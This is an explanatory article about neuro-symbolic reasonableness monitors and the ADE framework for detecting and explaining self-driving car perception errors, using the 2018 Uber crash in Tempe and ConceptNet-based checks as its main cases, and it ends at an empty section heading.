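# Explaining self-driving car errors with neural networks and commonsense knowledge, and using explanations as tests

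## What goes wrong inside a self-driving car, and what would it mean to explain it?

A self-driving car's software steers, brakes and accelerates based on what the car's sensors measure. Much of that software consists of neural networks, programs that learn from many examples instead of following rules an engineer wrote. Such cars now carry paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Their networks still make errors that a human driver would not, and their output comes without reasons, whether it is right or wrong. Since 2018 the computer scientist Leilani Gilpin, first at MIT and then at the University of California, Santa Cruz, has worked with colleagues to supply those reasons from outside the networks, by checking the output of a car's parts against everyday knowledge. Gilpin's usual example is camera software that reports a mailbox crossing the street. An ordinary perception system doesn't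 contain the fact that mailboxes can't do this.

### The parts of the car

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the traditional design as a chain of separate programs fed by sensors. Cameras record colour and texture. Lidar uses laser pulses to measure distance and produces a cloud of points, while radar also measures objects' speed and works better in bad weather. Perception software turns these readings into a list of objects, each with a position and a label such as "pedestrian". Tracking software follows each object from one moment to the next to work out its speed and heading. Prediction software extends each track a few seconds into the future, and planning software picks a path that keeps the car clear of the other objects. Control software then turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands, a step engineers call actuation.

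Each program works from the output of the one before it, so an error in one can cause errors in the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the example of a misread traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. Information is also lost between programs, because perception typically passes on only a box and a label for each object. But an engineer can inspect what each program passes on and find where the error began.

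End-to-end driving removes most of those places. A single network turns sensor data into steering and acceleration, and training adjusts the whole network at once. A small neural network called ALVINN, with 29 hidden units, steered a vehicle this way in 1989, but the approach became a serious commercial design only recently. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network. The term has since broadened, and the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies it to any system that couples its learned parts around the final driving behaviour, even if those parts remain distinct.

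This design makes decisions harder to trace. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) says that networks that go from images to actions with no language component offer no principled way to inspect their internal reasoning. Some current cars use a hybrid design instead. In the one described in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), by the robotaxi company Waymo, a fast component fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs objects, while a slower vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and produces text, handles scenes that need more interpretation. Waymo (2026) described the same split in August 2026. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* adds that the fast component breaks the scene into dozens of individual objects. This matters for everything that follows because a method that checks object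 labels needs a system that produces them. Waymo's design still does, but a network that goes straight from pixels to steering may never produce the label "mailbox".

### Errors, failures and explanations

Gilpin's MIT doctoral thesis, *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (2020), takes two terms from software engineering and adds two more. An error is an incorrect internal state of a system. A failure is outward behaviour that differs from what was expected and has consequences. If perception software labels a person in the road as a mailbox, that label is an error. The error does no harm if the car is already stopping for a red light. But if the planner treats the "mailbox" as stationary and the car hits the person, the collision is a failure.

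A justification is a statement of why an output is or is not reasonable, such as "this label is unreasonable, because a mailbox cannot move by itself." An explanation is a justification that also gives causes, context or consequences, and so answers a why-question: "the car did not brake because the software had labelled a pedestrian as a mailbox, and the planner treats mailboxes as objects that stay at the kerb." The first example is true and useful, but it does not explain why the network produced the label.

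That last question is very hard to answer from the network itself. Gilpin cites ResNet, a popular image classifier with about 50 million learned parameters, which performs about 10 billion arithmetic operations to label one picture. Printing all those operations would give a complete account of the label, but nobody could read it. A shorter account is readable but leaves things out, and Gilpin treats this tradeoff between completeness and interpretability as the central difficulty in explaining networks. In practice, the rest of the car receives a label, perhaps with a confidence score, but no explanation of why the network chose that label. Researchers have used a few pieces of tape to make a vision system classify a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign, and nothing in such an output marks it as strange.

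A commonsense knowledge base has the opposite strengths. It stores everyday facts in machine-readable form, usually as triples of two concepts and the relation between them. *How We Test Self-Driving Cars And How We Explain Their Failures*, a 2023 slide deck by Gilpin, shows sample entries from ConceptNet, one of the best-known collections, such as "an adult is a type of animal" and "an adult is bigger than a child". Anyone can read these entries and dispute them. But they are unorganised, as Gilpin concedes, since nobody arranged them with driving in mind. They also describe adults in general, so the knowledge base has no information about the particular shape forty metres ahead of the car.

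A neuro-symbolic system combines the two. The network recognises objects, the knowledge base supplies facts about those kinds of objects, and explicit rules connect them. One of Gilpin's rules is roughly that if something is animate and near a place, it can reasonably move there. The checker, which Gilpin calls a reasonableness monitor, accepts a woman crossing the street but rejects a mailbox doing the same, and it can report the fact that ruled the mailbox out. Mailboxes are inanimate in every city and all weathers, so the check should work even on a scene that appears nowhere in the training data. However, it will miss a wrong label that happens to make sense.

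### Why nobody can collect every rare case

Generality matters partly because engineers can't gather examples of everything that happens on a road. Nebot and Berrio Perez consider the range of driving situations effectively unbounded, with a "long tail" of events that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Engineers can spend years writing rules for these events and not finish. Learning from human drivers has the same problem, because recordings contain few or no examples of a rare event, and people react inconsistently to strange situations.

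Nebot and Berrio Perez are fairly optimistic that this problem can be overcome. Networks trained on millions of hours of fleet data respond sensibly to construction zones and emergency vehicles without anyone programming rules for them, and a second round of training in simulation can add dangerous events at will. This is a real argument against hand-written rules, but neither kind of training produces a list of what is still missing. Gilpin also points out that the most useful data are the hardest to get, because recordings of failures are mostly unavailable and it would be unethical to drive cars into bad situations to make them.

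Familiar situations, such as encountering a stopped school bus, can also stay unsolved. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the US road safety regulator was asking whether Waymo's 2025 software recall had worked.

### Tempe, Arizona, 18 March 2018

Gilpin and many others use the same crash as their test case. At 9:58 on a Sunday evening, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing its driving software on a modified Volvo SUV, with one human operator in the driver's seat. The car hit a 49-year-old woman at 39 mph as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue at a point with no crosswalk. She died at the scene.

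The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame. The investigators used the car's data to reconstruct what its software computed in the last seconds before the collision.

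| Seconds before impact | Label, and the sensor it came from | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other, meaning unknown object (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, unchanged (lidar) | Along the lane to the left of the SUV |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switching between static and along the left lane |
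| 2.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, unchanged (lidar) | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other (lidar) | Static, partly in the SUV's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the SUV's lane, fully in its way |

The right-hand column explains more than the middle one. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its label. For a vehicle in a lane, for instance, the goal was to follow that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the past positions, so after most label changes it treated the woman as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for the software to accumulate some past positions, it treated her as travelling up the left lane, parallel to the car. She was walking across the road, but the software did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

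The label "pedestrian" never appeared, and it might not have been enough. Uber's software gave pedestrians no explicit goal unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a midblock crossing from someone's measured speed, but only if it detected that person continuously and kept the label "pedestrian" throughout. (The NTSB is not quite consistent here. One passage of the report blames the missing crosswalk for the missing label itself, while a later one finds that the software could identify pedestrians and simply had no jaywalking goal to give them.)

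At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the object on the right, but at 1.2 seconds that plan was no longer possible. Avoiding the collision now required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared. In such cases, the design suppressed braking for one second while the software rechecked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, full braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the design did not allow full braking just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

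The operator had been looking down for most of the previous six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. It also cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against their growing complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's impaired decision to cross there and weak oversight by Arizona's transportation department. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of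 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

According to the final report on the crash, radar produced the first label and lidar every later one, so the instability was mostly within one sensor's output over about four seconds. Gilpin's thesis gives a different account, which the report does not support. It says the vision system produced the unstable label while lidar detected a moving object, and that the root cause was failed communication between parts of the car. The closest thing to failed communication in the report happened later in the process, when the prediction system discarded positions that perception had already measured.

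The difference affects what a commonsense check could have done. A vehicle on a road is reasonable, and so is a bicycle, so a check that looked at one label at a time would have passed nearly everything in the table, where only the sequence of labels was absurd. The software logged no sensor or system failures during the trip. The labels were wrong, but its engineers had designed it to discard the history and to delay for one second.

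Uber later changed each of these rules. The revised software kept an object's past positions when its label changed, allowed for jaywalking, dropped the delay, and braked even when it could only reduce the force of an impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a September 2018 version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

### Two jobs for an explanation

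In a 2023 workshop talk, *Explaining Self-Driving Cars for Accountable Autonomy*, Gilpin claimed two uses for explanations in driving: analysis after a failure, which is more familiar, and verification before deployment. Gilpin's 2018 slides, *Self-Explanation and Self-Driving*, list questions that analysis after a failure must answer, including whether the safety driver, the pedestrian or the vehicle was in error, and whether the sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to swerve. The NTSB could answer much of this for the Tempe crash because Uber's software had separate parts that recorded labels and predicted paths. A single network that turns camera images into steering commands would not, by default, leave the records needed for a table like the one above.

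The second use is to get the same kind of reasons early enough to act on them. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Operators had encountered jaywalkers on their drives and had trained with motorised dummy pedestrians, some of which jaywalked. If an engineer had checked the path the software predicted for a person crossing midblock, and the rule behind that prediction, they could have found the missing goal before anyone was hurt.

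## How can commonsense knowledge show that a perception makes no sense?

A reasonableness monitor can check a part without access to its inner workings, so it can be used on a neural network that nobody can interpret or planning software that a supplier keeps secret. The idea goes back to 2018, when Gilpin proposed in *Reasonableness Monitors* that each part of a machine should be able to explain what its neighbours are doing. If a part can't explain a neighbour's behaviour, that is evidence that the neighbour has failed or been subverted, or that communication has broken down.

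To check a perception, the monitor tries to show from everyday facts that the reported scene could happen, and it flags the scene if it can't. Gilpin and colleagues designed the first version to check only a short text description, such as "a mailbox crossing the street", which they assumed a captioning network would produce from the camera image.

### From a sentence to a verdict

The monitor first uses a standard language toolkit to tag each word with its part of speech. It then uses a short hand-written grammar to group the words into a noun phrase, a verb phrase and any prepositional phrases. In the mailbox sentence, the actor is "mailbox", the action is "cross" and the object is "street". A description needs at least an actor and a verb.

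English has thousands of verbs, far too many to write rules for one by one, so the monitor next reduces the verb to one of a few basic actions. These come from Conceptual Dependency, a theory that the AI researcher Roger Schank published in 1972. Schank wanted a way to represent the meaning of a sentence that did not depend on the words or the language used, and built it from a small set of primitive acts. Gilpin needed only the six physical ones:

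- PTRANS: a thing changes location.
- MOVE: a thing moves part of its own body.
- PROPEL: a thing applies force to another thing.
- INGEST: something goes into a thing, as in eating.
- EXPEL: something comes out of a thing.
- GRASP: a thing takes hold of another or becomes attached to it.

Gilpin reduced Schank's acts to five. She left out mental acts, such as passing on information, because they don't appear in descriptions of images. She also merged PTRANS with MOVE, because ConceptNet made it hard to tell which one a verb belonged to.

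The monitor matches verbs to primitives using anchor points, which are ordinary words that stand for each primitive in ConceptNet. It reduces the verb to its root form and searches for chains of "IsA" links from the verb to an anchor. The verb gets the primitive whose anchor is the fewest links away. For example, "cross" maps to MOVE, whose anchors are "move", "action" and "go". Gilpin chose some anchors because ConceptNet covered them well. "Ingest" has very few links, so "eat" and "drink" also stand for INGEST. A few verbs combine two primitives, such as "kick", which becomes PROPEL followed by MOVE. Gilpin entered these by hand.

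The nouns go through a similar search, which ends at a broad category such as person, animal or vehicle. Each primitive restricts which categories may fill its roles. The main restrictions are these:

| Category | Can be the actor in | Can be the object of |
|---|---|---|
| Person | All five | GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Animal | All five | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Vehicle | All five | MOVE, PROPEL |
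| Object | GRASP | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Plant | None | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Weather | PROPEL | None |

Vehicles need their own category because the monitor would otherwise treat a car as an object, and objects can't move by themselves. Gilpin lets vehicles move because humans control them, which is an odd assumption for a driverless car but harmless here. A description can fail because of its subject or its object. In "a man pushes the wind", pushing is a PROPEL action, which a man can perform, but wind isn't in any category of things that can be pushed.

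In a 2023 talk, Gilpin wrote the rule for MOVE, that an animate thing can reasonably move to a place near it, in logical form:

$$(x, \text{hasProperty}, \text{animate}) \land (x, \text{locatedNear}, y) \Rightarrow ((x, \text{MOVE}, y), \text{isA}, \text{REASONABLE})$$

A scene may contain several such statements, and the monitor accepts it only if every one of them is reasonable.

This rule gives a sufficient condition for a movement to be reasonable, but the monitor counts anything it cannot support as unreasonable. A verdict of "unreasonable" can therefore mean either that some fact rules the scene out or that ConceptNet lacks the fact that would have supported it.

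### A mailbox, a hurricane and a hamburger

In "a mailbox crosses the street", the verb maps to MOVE and the noun maps to the category "object". An object may not be the actor in MOVE, so the monitor rejects the description and gives that constraint as its reason. Gilpin's 2018 slides list three premises behind the verdict: a mailbox is a heavy object, it does not move, and it is located near a street. The last premise supports the description, since mailboxes belong beside streets, so the problem is the movement.

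If the description is "a mailbox crossed the street in a hurricane," the parser identifies "in a hurricane" as context. Hurricanes, earthquakes, tornadoes and floods are on a short list of extreme conditions that Gilpin wrote into the program without using ConceptNet. A hurricane changes the primitive from MOVE to PROPEL because an outside force can now move the mailbox. PROPEL allows weather as the actor and an object as the thing it pushes, so the monitor accepts the description.

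This is better than a fixed list of things that can't cross streets, but the exception is crude. The table has no entry for weight, so the monitor would accept a hurricane moving a concrete wall as readily as a mailbox. The monitor also depends on the description mentioning the context. If a mailbox crossed the street on a lorry and the caption left out the lorry, the monitor would reject a true report. Gilpin concedes that reasonableness should be a score rather than a yes or no, and began work on one based on the distance between words in a statistical model of their meanings.

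In the third example, the monitor wrongly judges "a hamburger crossing the street" to be reasonable. Its justification begins, "A hamburger is an animal that can move on its own." ConceptNet links "hamburger" to "food" and "food" to "animal", and the monitor followed both links to a category whose members can be actors in MOVE. Gilpin points out that the reasoning is sound even though the judgement is wrong.

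The written justification helps here because anyone who reads it can see which fact is false, and an engineer can delete the link from "food" to "animal" without retraining anything. A neural network's wrong label can't be corrected this way. On the road, however, nobody reads the justification, so the car would receive a confident judgment that a walking hamburger is reasonable.

### Why ConceptNet contains such links

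A chain of IsA links is only valid if each link holds for every member of the category. All hamburgers are food, but at most some food is or was an animal. ConceptNet does not enforce the distinction between "all" and "some". *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes over 21 million links between more than 8 million words and phrases, drawn from sources that include volunteers, online games that collect facts from players, dictionaries and older knowledge bases. That total overstates how much of the collection is common sense, because 18.1 million of the links come from Wiktionary, a volunteer-written dictionary, and mostly cover vocabulary in many languages. Statements like "a car is used for driving" come largely from the volunteers and the games.

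Most entries also represent words rather than meanings, so "lead" is a single entry whether it refers to the metal or to being in front. Speer and colleagues chose this design because ambiguous words are easy to extract from ordinary text. It works less well for a monitor, because a chain of links can treat "chicken" as a kind of meat in one link and as a bird in the next. Gilpin also lists as a concern the mismatch between ConceptNet's everyday words and Schank's primitives, which were supposed to be independent of any language.

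Later versions of ConceptNet fixed some of these problems. Speer (2021), in the *ConceptNet blog*, reports that version 5.7, from 2019, separates the senses of a word where the original source did, though much of the data still consists of ambiguous words. Version 5.8, from 2020, removed many offensive and obsolete associations that came from Wiktionary. Speer had not checked everything and could check only the English data. The clean-up made no significant difference to ConceptNet's scores on tests of word meaning.

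That last result suggests why links like "food is an animal" can persist. The main application that Speer and colleagues tested was helping language programs measure how closely words are related. Such a measure draws on many links, so a few bad ones have little effect. But a reasonableness monitor may base its judgment on a single chain of two links, so one bad link can reverse it. Language models have since become an alternative source of everyday facts, though they have faults too.

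### Beyond captions

Gilpin then rebuilt the monitor so that it could check other parts of the car. *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines* (Gilpin and Kagal, 2019) describes this version. For each part they want to monitor, engineers provide a log of its output in RDF, a web standard for storing triples, and a set of rules in AIR, a rule language built on RDF.

AIR records each rule it applies and the facts that triggered the rule, and the monitor turns this record into readable text. This text faithfully explains the monitor's verdict, because it reports the rules and facts that produced the verdict. It can't faithfully explain the network's output, because the monitor has no information about how the network arrived at it.

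The new version could check driving plans as well as captions. For a plan, the log contains the car's previous state and its planned next state, along with traffic lights, pedestrians and weather. The rules came from the Massachusetts driving manual. Gilpin wrote a script that flagged a sentence as a probable rule if it contained "if", "then", "else" or "because". The script produced 221 rules, and Gilpin manually discarded all but 90.

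Gilpin (2019), in *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*, gives some of these rules in full. Under one, a car violates the safe-driving policy if a pedestrian is in its path. Combined with a rule against sudden stops at high speed, this rule leads to the output "Since there is a pedestrian in the road, move is unreasonable." Engineers can replace the rules for another region, and would sometimes need to do so within a single state. Massachusetts allows right turns on red, for example, but most intersections around Boston ban them.

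Gilpin also tried to make the monitor learn rules by itself. In this test, a small robot car drove past red, yellow and green cones that stood in for traffic lights. The log recorded an error when the colours came in an order the rules did not allow, such as red straight after green. If the same error came up repeatedly, the system wrote a new rule permitting that order, unless a program that scored the tone of text rated the error's description as negative. The system did what Gilpin intended on all 15 cone sequences.

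The tone score was a weak safeguard, though. It rated "I saw a car run a red light" as neutral and a sentence saying that "nothing bad happened" as negative, presumably because of the word "bad". The system also had no way to take account of who was breaking a rule. In Gilpin's example, a car that keeps seeing emergency vehicles go through red lights should not learn a rule that lets it do the same. Gilpin concluded that a person would have to verify what such a system learned.

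In a later check that used measurements, Gilpin ran a monitor on nuScenes, a public dataset of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore with labelled boxes around the objects. One box, labelled as an adult pedestrian, measures 0.621 by 0.669 by 1.642 metres. The monitor's output, which Gilpin showed in the 2023 talk, was that the label is reasonable because adults are typically large people, they usually walk on the street, and these dimensions are about right. When Gilpin relabelled a pedestrian of exactly this size as a traffic cone, the monitor rejected the label because the object was too tall.

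The size check is more useful than the test for captions because it compares the label with something the sensors measured, so it can catch a label that sounds plausible but is wrong. A check on words alone would accept either "pedestrian" or "traffic cone", since both are ordinary things to find on a street. However, the size check needs sizes in metres, which an entry such as "an adult is bigger than a child" does not supply. It would also have missed the label "bicycle" in the Tempe crash, because a woman pushing a bicycle is about as long as a bicycle.

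### What the tests measured

For the caption monitor, Gilpin wrote 100 descriptions with a range of verbs, subjects, objects and contexts. Half were reasonable and half were not. The monitor judged 82 of them correctly, which is the 82% accuracy that Gilpin and Kagal report, where guessing would have scored about 50%. Gilpin traced 14 of the 18 mistakes to ConceptNet and the other four to the parser:

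| Type of mistake | Caused by ConceptNet | Caused by the parser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected a reasonable description | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Accepted an unreasonable description | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The false alarms in the top row are the bigger problem for a car. Nearly everything that happens on a road is reasonable, so even a modest false alarm rate would produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose that one description in a thousand is absurd, and that the monitor wrongly rejects a fifth of the reasonable ones, as it did in the test. Out of 1,000 descriptions it would flag about 200, and on average fewer than one of those would be absurd. Ordinary traffic may be easier to judge than Gilpin's deliberately varied sentences, and 50 examples of each kind give only a rough estimate. But the false alarm rate would have to be far lower before a car could rely on the monitor to decide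 when to brake. Fear of false alarms also led Uber to delay its car's braking by a second.

The test for driving plans had 24 cases, which combined four traffic light states (red, yellow, green or none), three actions (go forward, turn or stop) and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. The monitor got all 24 right. Gilpin gives this result little weight because the rules and their combinations are few enough to count. It shows that the rules work as their author intended, but not how well they would work with a cyclist, a broken traffic light or a police officer waving cars through. Gilpin and Kagal expected a working vehicle to need more complex rules, which might reduce accuracy.

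Gilpin also recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, to rate the monitor's explanations. They saw 40 explanations, half about captions and half about driving plans, with equal numbers of "reasonable" and "unreasonable" verdicts. One was "A laptop is an object that cannot move on its own." The raters scored each from 1 (not convincing) to 5 (very convincing), and the average was 3.94. Explanations for "reasonable" verdicts scored slightly higher than those for "unreasonable" ones, and explanations about captions scored slightly higher than those about driving plans, but neither difference was statistically significant.

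A convincing explanation may be false, and the raters were not asked to judge truth. The study also had no comparison group, such as fluent but wrong explanations, so we can't tell how much of the 3.94 came from good reasons and how much from clear sentences. None of the texts gave a cause for anything a network had done, so the raters were judging justifications.

The largest gap in the caption test is that it involved no neural network. Gilpin wrote the descriptions, decided which were reasonable and designed the rules for judging them, though interviews with potential customers informed the choice of cases. Gilpin names COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, as an obvious next step, but explains that it would be difficult because captions written by a network are often reasonable but don't match the picture.

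If a network captions a picture of a child on a scooter as "a man riding a bicycle", every step of the monitor's reasoning can be correct even though the caption is wrong. Gilpin accepts that checking whether a caption fits its image is much harder than checking whether it describes something possible. The monitor receives only the sentence, so it can't check it against the image. To catch this kind of error, the car needs a second source of information about the same object, such as the size and speed that its lidar measures.

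## What should the car believe when its parts disagree?

A second source of information helps only if the car can choose between the two sources when they conflict. Uber's test car had this problem with its brakes. Volvo's emergency braking was off during automated driving partly because of radar interference. Another reason, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the crash investigation, was that the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if Volvo's system and Uber's both told it to brake. Uber and Volvo wrote such a rule after the crash.

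Uber's perception software labelled objects by combining lidar, radar and camera data. To resolve conflicts, it ranked some tracking methods above others and favoured recent observations. A ranking like this always produces an answer, but it doesn't account for why each sensor's output might be right or wrong.

Gilpin designed Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE) to make that choice using reasons. ADE puts a reasonableness monitor around each part of the car and adds an explanation synthesizer that decides which part to trust when the monitors' explanations conflict. These explanations are mainly for the car itself to use. The conference paper on ADE, *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), calls them a "debugging language". In *Accountability Layers* (2023), Gilpin distinguishes these internal explanations from the account a person might want afterwards. Software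 can assemble that account from the internal explanations.

### From sensor output to a common language

Gilpin modelled ADE on human committees. A good committee can survive bad work by one member because the others can see and correct it. This is less efficient than giving each task to one person, but it makes it harder for one member to ruin the result. In Gilpin's simplified car, the members are three subsystems: vision, lidar and "tactics", which covers the brakes, steering and power.

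ADE works in three steps. It first translates each part's output into symbols, because a cloud of lidar points can't be checked against the word "bicycle" until both are in the same form. Vision software already outputs words. For lidar, a program turns the points into statements about each object's size and movement. For tactics, another program finds where the brake and steering readings change and summarises what the car was doing between those changes, such as moving fast and straight ahead.

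A monitor then checks each description against rules for that part, using commonsense rules for perception and safe-driving rules for tactics. If the monitor judges a description unreasonable, the synthesizer gives that part's output less weight but doesn't discard it. If vision software labels the same spot as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn, the labels are unreliable, but they are still evidence that something is there.

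Finally, the synthesizer compares the monitors' explanations. If they agree, it writes a summary of the scene. If they conflict, it builds an argument tree, which sets out every condition that must hold for the car to meet its priorities, along with the facts for and against each condition. An engineer can add or remove a fact and see whether the conclusion changes.

### The priorities and the definition of a threat

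The synthesizer settles conflicts using four priorities, in this order:

1. Passenger safety
2. Passengers' perceived safety
3. Passenger comfort
4. Efficiency, such as a short route

Gilpin implemented only the first. It depends on the definition of a threat. An object $x$ is a threat in state $s$, a snapshot of the car and its surroundings, exactly when it is moving, near the car and large:

$$\text{threat}(x,s) \iff \text{moving}(x,s) \land \text{near}(x,s) \land \text{large}(x,s)$$

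The passengers are safe between state $s$ and the next state $t$ if the car keeps the same velocity $v$ and no object is a threat in either state:

$$\text{velocity}(s)=v \,\land\, \text{velocity}(t)=v \,\land\, \neg\exists x\,[\text{threat}(x,s) \lor \text{threat}(x,t)] \Rightarrow \text{safe}$$

Here $v$ is a description such as "fast and forward" and not an exact speed, so small changes don't count.

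To build the tree, the synthesizer starts from the conclusion "the passenger is safe" and works backwards through the rules that could establish it. This gives three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The car has velocity $v$ in state $s$ and still has it in the next state, $t$.
- In state $s$, every object is either not moving, not near or not large.
- In state $t$, the same is true of every object.

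These definitions are simple enough to check by hand, so their gaps are easy to find. A lorry parked across the lane doesn't count as a threat because it isn't moving, so the passengers count as safe while the car approaches it at a steady 40 mph. Gilpin mentions nails and potholes as hazards because they can puncture a tyre and cause an accident, but they don't count as threats either, since they are neither large nor moving. A car that brakes for a red light fails the first condition because its velocity changes. A usable version would need at least the speed of each object relative to the car, and some allowance for sensible braking.

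### The Tempe crash in simulation

Gilpin, in *System-wide Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, applied ADE to a simulation of the Uber crash, starting about six seconds before impact. The simulation ran in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and Gilpin repeated it three times to check that the results were consistent. ADE analysed the logs afterwards, so it was never in control of the simulated car. The three monitors produced these results:

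| Part | Description | Verdict | Main facts passed on | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Label switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Unreasonable | The labels conflict, but the location is consistent | Discount the vision output |
| Lidar | An object is moving across the street | Reasonable | Object 4 is large and moving | Avoid the object |
| Tactics | The car has moved quickly and straight for 10 seconds | Reasonable | Speed is fast, direction is forward | Proceed |

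Each fact is a triple, such as (object 4, moving, true). One recommendation is to avoid the object and another is to proceed, so the synthesizer checks object 4 against the tree. The object would pass if it were not moving, not near or not large, but it is moving, near and large. The synthesizer therefore adds the triple (object 4, IsA, threat), which none of the monitors supplied. This threat violates the passenger safety priority, so the synthesizer accepts the lidar output and discounts the vision output.

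Its advice starts, "The best option is to veer and slow down." It gives three reasons: the car is going too fast to stop suddenly, the vision output is inconsistent, and the lidar output strongly supports avoiding the object.

Slowing down was good advice, but the car didn't need to stop suddenly. According to the NTSB, the car was travelling at 44 mph and was about 350 feet (107 metres) from the pedestrian when its sensors first detected her. From those figures, it could have stopped in that distance by braking steadily at about 1.8 metres per second squared, roughly a quarter of Uber's limit.

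The advice to veer is more doubtful, because it doesn't include a direction. The pedestrian was walking from the car's left to its right, so veering right would have taken the car towards where she was going. Uber's plan to pass her on that side lasted only 0.3 seconds. ADE's model of the car has no part that predicts where an object will go, so ADE has no basis for choosing a side.

### Did ADE find the cause?

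Gilpin describes the three-part model as the minimum needed to detect and explain the cause of the crash. The simulation supports a weaker claim, because Gilpin created much of the conflict by hand. Gilpin took the sequence of vision labels from the NTSB's preliminary report and entered it as the output of a vision system, without using a neural network to produce it. CARLA also couldn't simulate a person pushing a bicycle, so Gilpin added noise to the lidar data to make the detected object about as long as a bicycle. This may have affected the result, because size is one of the three conditions for a threat.

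The simulation tests ADE's reasoning, and it does show that the rules turn these symbols into sensible priorities and explain them readably. To test ADE's diagnosis, Gilpin would have needed records in which nobody had already decided which part was at fault.

Taken literally, the diagnosis also conflicts with the NTSB's timeline, in which nearly all the unstable labels came from lidar, the sensor the car is supposed to trust over its cameras. A more charitable reading is that the car should trust an object's position and movement over its label, since ADE's lidar part supplies size and movement while its vision part supplies labels. Uber made a similar change after the crash by keeping an object's past positions even if its label changed.

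Even on this reading, ADE would have needed data showing that the object was moving, which the real car often lost. When lidar first detected the pedestrian, the software had no history for her, and NTSB investigators found that it could not determine her velocity. It then discarded her history each time it gave her a new label. At those moments ADE might have received no data showing that she was moving, and the tree would then not have counted her as a threat. Radar had estimated her speed when it first detected her, but Gilpin's model has no radar.

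The model also leaves out the prediction software, the one-second braking delay and the human operator, which are central to the NTSB's account. ADE can't trace an error to a part it doesn't monitor. Gilpin accepts that the method requires knowledge of how the machine is built. Engineers could add monitors for the missing parts, but they would first have to suspect that those parts could contribute to an error.

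ADE improves on a monitor that checks one label at a time, since it can reject a sequence of labels that are each plausible on their own. In Tempe the label had changed several times by 2.7 seconds before impact, so this check could have raised an alarm by then. A more convincing test would use the car's recordings, as Uber did when it ran its revised software on the sensor data from the crash. That software differed from the original in several ways, so its success doesn't show which change mattered most.

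### Errors inserted into real driving data

Gilpin's larger experiment used the small version of the nuScenes dataset, which contains 18,538 labelled objects. People had corrected these labels by hand, so Gilpin had to add errors. In each frame, a program altered about half the objects at random, either swapping an object's label for another or changing its size. The size changes were at most two standard deviations, because larger ones, such as making a car 20 metres wide, would be too easy to catch.

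Gilpin compared three settings. Without a synthesizer, ADE reported every error that any monitor found. In the next setting, it always preferred one arbitrarily chosen part. In the last, it used the safety priority, which gave threatening objects more weight. The results are averages over 10 random runs, as percentages of all objects:

| Setting | Correct judgements | False positives | False negatives |
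|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| One part always preferred | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% |

Always preferring one part reduced missed errors but slightly increased false alarms, while the safety priority reduced both. This is the best evidence that the synthesizer adds something beyond the monitors. Some of the remaining mistakes come from the design of the test, which allowed size changes close to zero, and a box that is a centimetre too long is hardly an error. Gilpin reports that both kinds of mistake nearly disappear when the size changes are much larger.

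The inserted errors were also easier in some ways than real ones. Each affected one randomly chosen object in a single frame, while real sensor faults can affect many objects at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists combinations such as an unstable lidar scanner in fog, which creates irregular, moving blind spots. Gilpin looked for a trained detector whose real errors on nuScenes she could use instead, but didn't find a suitable one. She also left out errors that last several frames, because they require tracking objects over time, so the experiment did not test the check on changing labels that was so important in the Tempe simulation.

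ADE correctly rejected the traffic cone label that Gilpin had given to a pedestrian, but its explanation ended with a worrying line, "Ignoring objects detected to the right." The pedestrian was on the right, so a car that acted on this message would ignore the pedestrian. That would violate Gilpin's own principle that a bad label should not erase the detection.

### What happens when errors are rare

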